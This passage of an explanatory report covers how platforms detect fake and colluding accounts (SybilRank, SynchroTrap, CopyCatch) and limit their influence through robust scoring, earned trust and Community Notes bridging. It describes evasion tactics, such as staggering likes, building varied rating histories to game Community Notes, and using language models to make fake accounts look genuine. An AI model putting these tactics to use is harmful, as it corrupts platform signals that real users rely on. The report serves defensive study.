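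Cao and colleagues tested the ranking at Tuenti by checking the 2,000 lowest-ranked accounts, all of which were fake. They then checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000, starting from the bottom. In the lowest 200,000 accounts, about 90% were fake. Above that, the share fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%, because fakes with many real friends rank higher. Tuenti's staff would need an estimated 570 hours to find 180,000 fakes with SybilRank, or about 10,300 hours by following up users' reports. The test doesn't show what share of all fakes SybilRank missed. Tuenti kept that figure confidential.

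Even a few friendships with real users can make fake accounts hard to detect. In a simulation with 10,000 real Facebook users and 5,000 fakes, Cao and colleagues gave the fakes 1,500 friendships with real users, or three for every ten fakes. A random real user then ranked above a random fake only 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Social Turing Tests* reports that attackers create realistic fakes that befriend real users, which makes most automated detection ineffective.

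Boshmaf (2016) describes Íntegro, a later system than SybilRank. It predicts which real users are likely to accept fakes as friends. *Integro* explains that the system then gives those users' friendships less weight, so less trust reaches the fakes. At Tuenti, the share of flagged accounts that were fake was up to ten times as high with Íntegro as with SybilRank. No share can exceed 100%, so the tenfold gain must have come in a part of the ranking where at most 10% of the accounts SybilRank flagged were fake.

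SybilRank also doesn't work on new users, because even real ones have few friends, so Cao and colleagues left out very recent accounts. *Friend or Faux* (2020) presents SybilEdge, a system for Facebook that looks at who a new account sends friend requests to and how those people respond. It can pick out fakes after only a few requests. Neither method would help a shop or video site where users don't add each other as friends.

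### Accounts that act at the same time

An operator who sells likes has to deliver them to customers' pages, usually by a deadline, using a limited number of accounts. This produces the lockstep behaviour that Google's system looked for at YouTube. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a Facebook system that looks for this pattern in likes of Pages, which are the profiles of businesses and other organisations.

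CopyCatch flags a group of at least n accounts if they have all liked the same m Pages, with the likes for each Page falling within a short period. These periods can be at different times for different Pages, so an operator can't avoid detection just by waiting a month before the next order. The system also tolerates a few missing likes.

Facebook keeps its limits secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example with 20 accounts, five Pages and one week. Suppose an operator has 1,000 accounts and 100 Pages to promote. Without CopyCatch, the accounts could produce 100,000 likes in a day. With it, all 1,000 accounts could like the first four Pages, but only 19 could like each of the rest:

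4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes

After that, each Page could gain fewer than 20 likes a week. This calculation assumes the operator deals with the Pages one by one. A cleverer plan might produce more likes, but finding the best one means solving an extension of a mathematical problem that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and nobody has solved in general.

CopyCatch works for actions that an account can take only once, such as liking a Page. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to repeated actions with SynchroTrap, which Facebook used on both Facebook and Instagram. SynchroTrap counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour. The object can be a target, such as a Page, or the internet address that the action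 came from. The similarity of two accounts over a week, say, is

similarity = matched actions ÷ (first account's actions + second account's actions − matched actions)

If one account likes 10 Pages, another likes 12, and 8 of the likes match, the similarity is 8 ÷ 14, or 57%. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts above a chosen similarity and treats all accounts connected by these links as one group. It discards small groups, because Facebook's security team found that only groups with more than about 200 members consisted almost entirely of malicious accounts.

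In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 groups containing more than two million accounts in total. The last column shows what Facebook's security staff found when they checked random samples by hand.

| Activity | Groups | Accounts | Actions | Checked accounts that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Page likes | 201 | 730,000 | 357 million | 99.0% |
| Instagram follows | 531 | 589,000 | 65 million | 99.7% |
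| App installations | 74 | 164,000 | 4 million | 100% |
| Photo uploads | 29 | 120,000 | 48 million | 100% |
| Logins | 321 | 564,000 | 29 million | 100% |

Facebook's other detection systems had missed about 88% of these accounts that month, though there was no earlier system to compare with for app installations and photo uploads. Even with 99% accuracy, about 7,300 of the accounts flagged for Page likes would have been innocent.

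SynchroTrap and SybilRank find partly different accounts. Cao, Yang and colleagues ran SybilRank on Facebook's friendships and checked where it ranked the accounts that SynchroTrap had caught. Many ranked low, and 80% of those caught installing apps were in the lowest quarter. But others ranked in the middle or near the top, so they must have been well connected to real users.

Many of these accounts belonged to real people. Beutel and colleagues investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught and confirmed that deceit had produced the likes in all of them. Only five groups involved fake accounts, while the other 17 involved malware, stolen passwords or people whom attackers had tricked. With only 22 groups checked, the error rate could still be up to about 13%. Of the accounts that SynchroTrap caught installing apps, 29% were fake, while attackers had gained control of 43%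 through malware and 21% by tricking the owners. All the published percentages match fourteenths rounded to the nearest percent, so they could come from as few as 14 accounts.

When CopyCatch caught accounts, Facebook removed some of their likes from the previous month and stopped them from liking Pages for a month, which presumably punished many people whose accounts had been hijacked by malware. With SynchroTrap, Facebook cancelled only actions that matched at least one action by every other account in the group, which keeps most of the real activity of a hijacked account's owner.

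### Real users who lend their accounts

In a collusion network, real users let a service use their accounts to like other members' posts, and get likes for their own posts in return. The largest known networks on Facebook relied on access tokens, codes that let an app act for a user without the password. Members obtained tokens through popular apps with weak security settings and handed them to the network.

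Researchers joined several of these networks with decoy accounts, repeatedly asked for likes, and recorded which accounts supplied them. They identified more than a million colluding accounts. DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018) studied five services that inflate people's popularity on Instagram and found that the services brought in more than $1 million a month.

SybilRank's main assumption fails for collusion networks because their members are real people with real friends, so trust reaches them as easily as it reaches anyone else.

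The assumption behind CopyCatch and SynchroTrap is also weaker for large networks, which don't have to use the same accounts for every post. Suppose a network has a million members and delivers 500 likes to each of 10,000 posts in a week, choosing members at random each time. Each member would give five likes on average. Only about one pair of members in 400 would have liked a post in common, and that pair's similarity would be about 11%. If a farm used the same 500 accounts for every post, the similarity between any two of them would be close to 100%.

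Facebook couldn't close the accounts, because their owners were genuine users it wanted to keep. It couldn't shut down the apps, because millions of people used them legitimately, and changing how all apps log in would have made work harder for developers. Working with the researchers, it tried various limits on how often an app could act for a user, then other measures. Together, these reduced the abuse without making the platform less usable for developers.

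That result suggests looking at how an action reached the platform as well as who took it. If the log records which app sent each like, engineers can leave out likes from an abused app and keep the rest of the member's activity. The log may also show activity that normal viewers could not produce. *Blackmarket-driven Collusion on Online Media* (2020) shows a YouTube video with far more likes than views. Researchers attributed this to services that used members' login details to send likes through YouTube's API without playing the video.

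Language models could weaken some of these defences too. The Vietnamese phone farms mentioned earlier already use AI to write comments that suit each post. An account that can hold a conversation may befriend real users more easily, which would raise its position in SybilRank. Better writing would not hide a group from SynchroTrap, which compares only what accounts act on and when. But software that gives each account its own interests and timetable could make the group look less synchronised.

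### When half of the flagged accounts are real

A detector can be very accurate and still be wrong about half the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1% are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes, along with 9,900 of the 990,000 real accounts:

share of flagged accounts that are fake = 9,500 ÷ (9,500 + 9,900) = 49%

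The detector wrongly flags a small share of real accounts, but there are 99 times as many real accounts as fakes. The table shows how the result changes with the detector's error rate and the number of fakes. In every row, the detector catches 95% of the fakes.

| Accounts that are fake | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Real accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
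| 1% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |

If 1% of accounts are fake and 99% of the accounts a detector flags must be fake, it can wrongly flag only about one real account in 10,000. SynchroTrap reached a similar level partly by ignoring small groups, so it missed some fakes. Tuenti's staff instead checked suspicious accounts by hand. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues write that no detector of this kind could sort accounts into real and fake with an acceptable number of false alarms.

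The harm from a false alarm depends on what the platform does next. A real person who gets a CAPTCHA loses a few seconds, but one whose account is closed may lose years of messages and photos. Facebook reported banning nearly 13.7 billion fake accounts between October 2017 and June 2020 (Gratian, 2021, *The fake account problem on social media platforms*). If one in a thousand of those bans was wrong, Facebook banned nearly 13.7 million real accounts.

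As with GFDN's flags on Taobao, false alarms matter less when a platform only wants to clean a training log. If the platform in the first example removes all 19,400 flagged accounts, it reduces the share of fakes from 1% to about 0.05% and loses only 1% of its real users' data. This would be worthwhile if the detector picked those real users at random.

### Whose preferences disappear

False alarms are more common among people who use a platform in unusual ways. Suppose 10,000 of the 990,000 real users belong to a small language community, and the detector wrongly flags half of them but only 0.5% of everyone else:

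50% × 10,000 + 0.5% × 980,000 = 5,000 + 4,900 = 9,900

The overall rate of false alarms is still 1%, but the platform has lost half its data on this community's tastes. A song with 4,000 plays, all from the community, now appears to have about 2,000, so the recommender shows it to fewer people.

SybilRank could easily rank real users too low if staff choose all their trusted accounts from the main population, because little trust then reaches communities with few links to it. When Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues simulated a network of five communities, SybilRank worked better with trusted accounts in all five than in only one. At Tuenti, they used software to identify communities, then chose about 100 accounts to check across the large ones. This protects only communities that the software finds and the staff include. Someone who has just moved to a new country and knows few people there may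 still rank low.

Methods based on timing can mistake people who do things together for accounts controlled by one operator. Fans may agree to play a new album every evening for a week, and students may all open the same video during a lesson. A shared internet address doesn't prove shared control either, since a few addresses each served more than 100,000 Facebook users in a day. SynchroTrap's designers found that ordinary users usually act at varied times, but that may not be true of people who use the platform for only one thing.

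Some detectors learn from accounts that staff have already labelled as fake. Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues point out in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that these detectors miss attacks that staff failed to label. Looking for any unusual behaviour could catch new attacks, but it increases the risk of wrongly flagging genuine people with unusual habits.

People who open second accounts to hide their identity or play games may also use them to watch videos they really like. Those views give a recommender good evidence of their preferences, but the likes that a real person's account gives through a collusion network do not. A platform that removes every fake account from its training data will therefore lose some good evidence and still keep misleading likes from real accounts.

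These mistakes are hard to correct because the people affected don't know that their clicks no longer count. At most, they notice that their recommendations have got worse, so they don't appeal as they could if their account disappeared. The platform could look for these mistakes by checking a random sample of flagged accounts by hand and comparing the rate of false alarms by language, country, account age and number of friends. If the rate is much higher for one group, the platform could require stronger evidence before removing that group's data, or give doubtful accounts less weight instead of ignoring them.

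## Limiting how much each account can count

A platform can also limit how much each account counts, so that a fake account has little effect even if the platform fails to detect it. Some designs give every account the same small limit. Others give each account a trust weight, a number that sets how much its behaviour counts, and make accounts earn a higher one.

### Averages that resist a few fakes

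Suppose eight honest viewers rate a video 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 6 out of 10, and fake accounts all rate it 10. The table shows the resulting score under four methods. The clipped mean is the average after any rating more than 2 points above or below the median is changed to exactly 2 points above or below it.

| Method | Honest ratings only | With 2 fakes | With 10 fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.75 | 5.8 | 7.7 |
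| Median | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Clipped mean | 4.75 | 5.2 | 9.1 |
| Regularised median | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

When two of the ten ratings are fake, the median is the best of the four, because it doesn't depend on how extreme a rating is. But once fake ratings outnumber honest ones, they control the median. They also control the clipped mean, since its clipping limits depend on the median. Fake ratings can easily outnumber honest ones on a site with millions of items, where most items have few ratings and some have none.

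Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, therefore look for a guarantee that doesn't depend on an honest majority. They call it Lipschitz resilience. For every item and every voter, whatever the ratings are, it requires

|score with everyone's ratings − score without that voter's ratings| ≤ L

where L is a limit that the platform chooses. F fake accounts can then move a score by at most F × L. The mean and the median both fail this test. If nobody else has rated an item, for example, a single fake rating becomes its score.

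The regularised median in the table passes. It is the score z that minimises

z² ÷ (2L) + sum of |z − rating| over all the ratings

Each rating pulls the score towards itself with the same force, however extreme the rating is, while the first term pulls the score back towards zero. With L set at 0.1, as in the table, ten fake ratings add exactly one point. But the eight honest viewers can raise the video's score only to 0.8, far below the 5 that most of them would consider fair. The video would need 50 ratings to reach a score of 5, even if every viewer gave it a 5.

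A second method from the same paper is a clipped mean whose range widens as more people rate the item. If all ratings lie between −10 and 10 and L is 0.1, it equals the ordinary mean once there are 800 ratings. Clipping can therefore affect only the scores of items with few ratings.

Lê-Nguyên Hoang, a co-author of the paper, belongs to the association behind Tournesol, a public project in which volunteers rate videos. Tournesol combines a cap on each user's effect with vouching, in which users confirm that others are real people. It needs something like vouching because the cap applies to accounts rather than people. With L at 0.1, 100 fake accounts can move a score by 10 points, and they would cost about $10 at ten cents per phone verification, the price on many platforms. Vouching makes extra accounts harder to get, but as Douceur warned, a few fakes that get in can vouch for others.

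### Influence that accounts have to earn

Another approach gives new accounts almost no influence and lets them earn more by being useful. Resnick and Sami published one such algorithm, the Influence Limiter, in 2007 and summarised it in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008).

Suppose a recommender predicts how much Alice will like a film, and Bob's rating of the film changes that prediction. If Alice later rates the film herself, the recommender can work out whether Bob made the prediction better or worse. It keeps a running total for him and limits his effect on the next prediction so that

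largest harm Bob can do next ≤ c ÷ n + his net improvement so far

The number of fake accounts the platform wants to withstand is n, and the total damage it will accept from them is c. If n is 1,000 and c is 1, Bob starts with an allowance of 0.001. A fake account could rate honestly until it had improved predictions by 0.2, then do 0.201 of damage, but the net harm would be 0.001. A thousand such accounts could do no more than 1 of net harm in total.

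Honest newcomers also start at 0.001, so the recommender ignores most of what they contribute at first. If each useful rating doubled Bob's allowance, he would need about ten to reach 1, or about 20 if the platform had to withstand a million fakes. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater grows with the logarithm of n ÷ c, and that no algorithm with the same guarantee can avoid this in the worst case. A recommender that had to withstand an unlimited number of fakes would have to discard every honest rating.

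The guarantee covers only the immediate change in a prediction. A fake rating can also distort predictions made after more ratings arrive, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

Yu, Shi and colleagues (2009) designed DSybil for sites such as Digg, where users voted for news stories they found interesting. They objected to rewarding early votes, as the Influence Limiter can, because fake accounts could rush to vote for a story that was bound to be popular anyway. DSybil rewards votes only when the user receiving recommendations still needed help to find the story.

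Every account starts with no trust. If the accounts that voted for a story have a combined trust of at least 1, DSybil can recommend the story to Alice. If no story reaches 1, it picks one at random. Her verdict then changes the voters' trust:

- If the story was good and its voters' combined trust was below 1, the voters with no trust share 0.5 between them, and then every voter's trust doubles.
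- If the story was good but had already reached 1, nothing changes.
- If the story was bad, every voter's trust halves.

Suppose a million fakes vote for a good story that no trusted account has found. If Alice reads it, they share a total trust of 0.5, which doubles to 1, so they can get her to read one bad story. That halves their trust to 0.5, and they have to help her find another good story before they can fool her again. A hundred fakes would be in the same position, because the total they share is fixed.

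The fakes do more harm by slowing down honest voters. If one honest person votes for the same story as the million fakes, that person gets a millionth of the trust, which needs about 20 more doublings to reach 1 on its own. This is why the number of bad stories Alice reads grows with the logarithm of the number of fakes. The limit on that number is proportional to D × log M, where M is the largest number of fakes voting for any one story and D is the smallest number of people with Alice's taste whose votes cover most of the good stories. Raising M from a million to 10 billion increases the limit by less than two-thirds. Yu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better under their assumptions.

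DSybil's designers estimated D from a year of Digg data, with 44.7 million votes on 36,103 stories. They assumed that one user in 100 shared Alice's taste, and found that fewer than five of those users covered 60% of the stories, because a few users voted on a great many. They then added an invented bad story for every real one. Even with 10 billion fake votes per story, at most about 12% of what Alice read would be bad, or about 4% if she had used DSybil for a month before the attack. These percentages are calculated upper limits, not results of actual attacks. They assume that Alice judges each story as simply good or bad and stays long enough for trust to build up.

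### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes adds short corrections to misleading posts on X. According to X, a note appears once enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that this requirement replaced a majority rule in March 2022.

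Contributors rate notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula that predicts each rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average, i_u is how generous the rater is, and i_n is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings, and a note needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear.

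For one note, this amounts to drawing a straight line through its ratings, with the raters' positions along the bottom. The height of the line in the middle of the political scale, minus μ and i_u, gives i_n. Suppose μ and i_u are both 0.17, and two notes each get 90 helpful ratings out of 100:

| Who rated the note | Height in the middle | i_n | Appears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 people at −0.5 say helpful, 10 at +0.5 say not helpful | 0.5 | 0.16 | No |
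| 45 of 50 people on each side say helpful | 0.9 | 0.56 | Yes |

If we leave out the penalty that the algorithm puts on large values, a thousand more helpful ratings from the first side wouldn't raise the first note's score, so an operator can't succeed just by adding accounts that all behave alike.

But an account's position on the scale comes from its past ratings, so an operator can give accounts histories that put them on different sides and then have them all support the same note. Using real data, Selvam and colleagues simulated how many extra ratings it would take to lift a note above the threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores, and for up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold. None of the notes that scored low enough to count as "not helpful" could be lifted above it with so few ratings. The researchers estimated that ten accounts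 and ten ratings would cost about $30.50, almost all of it for phone plans, because X accepts only numbers from trusted carriers.

These figures apply to the core formula alone. X also looks for accounts that keep rating the same notes, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. During the research, X added another check, which recalculates a note's score using only ratings it had requested from contributors. An operator can't choose which accounts X asks, so if X asked 1% of contributors, the operator would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost to about $3,000. Four of the study's seven authors work on Community Notes, and the study doesn't report how well the new check works in practice.

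Coordinated ratings can also keep a note hidden. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings in which some raters marked down every helpful note from one side. When these raters made up 20% of the total, all the helpful notes they targeted stayed hidden, while other notes were hardly affected. If the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated one side's notes, as few as 5% could be enough. Even 5% is a large group, since X's data contained about 1.15 million raters, but a group targeting only a few notes could be much smaller. The simulation included X's filter for unreliable raters but not all its other safeguards.

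Real users can coordinate too. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note as not helpful. The note had been visible but lost that status after about a day. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused this. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 other such appeals by that channel and another.

Requiring agreement also means that few notes are published, and usually only after a delay. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that only 8.3% of notes written up to January 2025 were published, after an average of 26 hours. The share had peaked at 13.1% in March 2024 and was 8.2% in May 2025. Many of the other notes may have been rightly withheld, but in the simulations at least 30% of the helpful notes were not published even when every rater was honest.

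### One account per person

All these designs would work better if nobody could have more than one account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes tools that would let people show they are real while protecting their privacy. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. Cryptography can then let the holder prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing their name, while preventing them from using it to open a second account there.

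The best argument for such credentials is that they deal with the cause of the problem by turning a cap on each account into a cap on each person. An operator who could move a score by 10 points with 100 accounts could then move it by only 0.1. Credentials also don't depend on how an account behaves, so they would still work if AI programs learned to imitate people perfectly.

But somebody has to check who is applying for a credential. Yu and colleagues warn that checking passports or credit cards raises privacy concerns and drives users away. Cryptography can hide a person's identity from a website, but it can't stop an issuer from keeping records or a government from refusing credentials to its critics. Like any identity check, credentials would also exclude some real people. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that stricter checks on Community Notes would shut out legitimate contributors.

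Credentials also can't stop a real person from selling a vote. At the five to ten cents paid for most of the online tasks that Héder recorded, 1,000 votes from real people might cost $50 to $100, which is no more than phone verification for 1,000 fake accounts. But an operator can use the same fake accounts for many customers, whereas real people have to be paid every time. Designs based on past behaviour give some protection against bought votes. DSybil treats a bribed account like any other fake, and halves its trust in the account whenever Alice reads a bad story the account voted for.

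### From ratings to views and clicks

A cap on each account is the limit that carries over most easily to views and clicks, because the platform doesn't need to know who was right. If streaming services had counted only the first 50 plays a day from each of Michael Smith's 1,040 planned accounts, his daily total would have fallen from 661,440 to 52,000. The cap would have to apply to an account's total plays rather than to its plays of each song.

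A service could also cap an account's effect on royalties by dividing each subscriber's payment only among the music that subscriber played. An account could then never earn its operator more than the operator had paid for it. Someone who wanted a higher chart position could still buy accounts, and per-account caps would not limit anonymous page views.

The Influence Limiter and DSybil are harder to adapt because they need Alice's later verdict. Resnick and Sami count browsing and buying as ratings, and Yu and colleagues suggest using the time she spends reading a story. Such signals could work for her own recommendations, since she has no reason to mislead a system that serves her. But if the system treated a click as approval, fake accounts could gain influence by promoting videos whose misleading titles get her to click. A public chart has no equivalent of Alice's verdict, because no later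 event shows which plays came from people who wanted to hear the song.

Bridging, the method behind Community Notes, would also need to be applied carefully. A recommender could use it to favour videos that people with very different histories watch to the end, but some of those videos may just make everyone angry. Bridging would also favour broadly popular music over jazz or metal, even though metal fans don't need jazz fans to share their taste.

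X's newest check may be the most useful one to copy. A recommender already chooses which videos to show to whom, so it could learn only from the reactions of accounts it had picked at random to see a video. Fake accounts that went straight to a customer's video would then have no effect on training, and an operator would need enough accounts for the recommender to show the video to some of them by chance. But the platform would also lose the evidence from people who searched for the video, who are often the ones who want it most.

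### Newcomers and minority tastes

Every design that makes accounts earn influence slowly also delays the influence of honest newcomers. Many people rate only a few items, so they may leave before their ratings count for much. The recommender then learns mainly from its heaviest users, whose tastes may differ from those of other users.

People with unusual tastes get less protection because fewer others can help them. In the Digg calculation, with 10 billion fake votes per story, the limit on bad recommendations was about 12% for someone who shared a taste with 1% of users, but 3.8% for someone who shared it with 10%. Yu and colleagues didn't calculate limits for tastes shared by less than 1% of users.

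Small groups can also lose out when everyone shares one score. If a video in a minority language has only eight ratings, the regularised median keeps its score close to zero however much those eight people liked it. A platform could calculate separate scores for each language, but then someone running fake accounts would need fewer of them to dominate the scores for smaller languages.

*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2016) shows that users can be protected without favouring the majority. Its method is for users who must repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even if their tastes are incompatible, and the most each user can lose doesn't depend on how many users there are. But the method relies on repeated dealings, and a single view of a stranger's video gives it very little to learn from.
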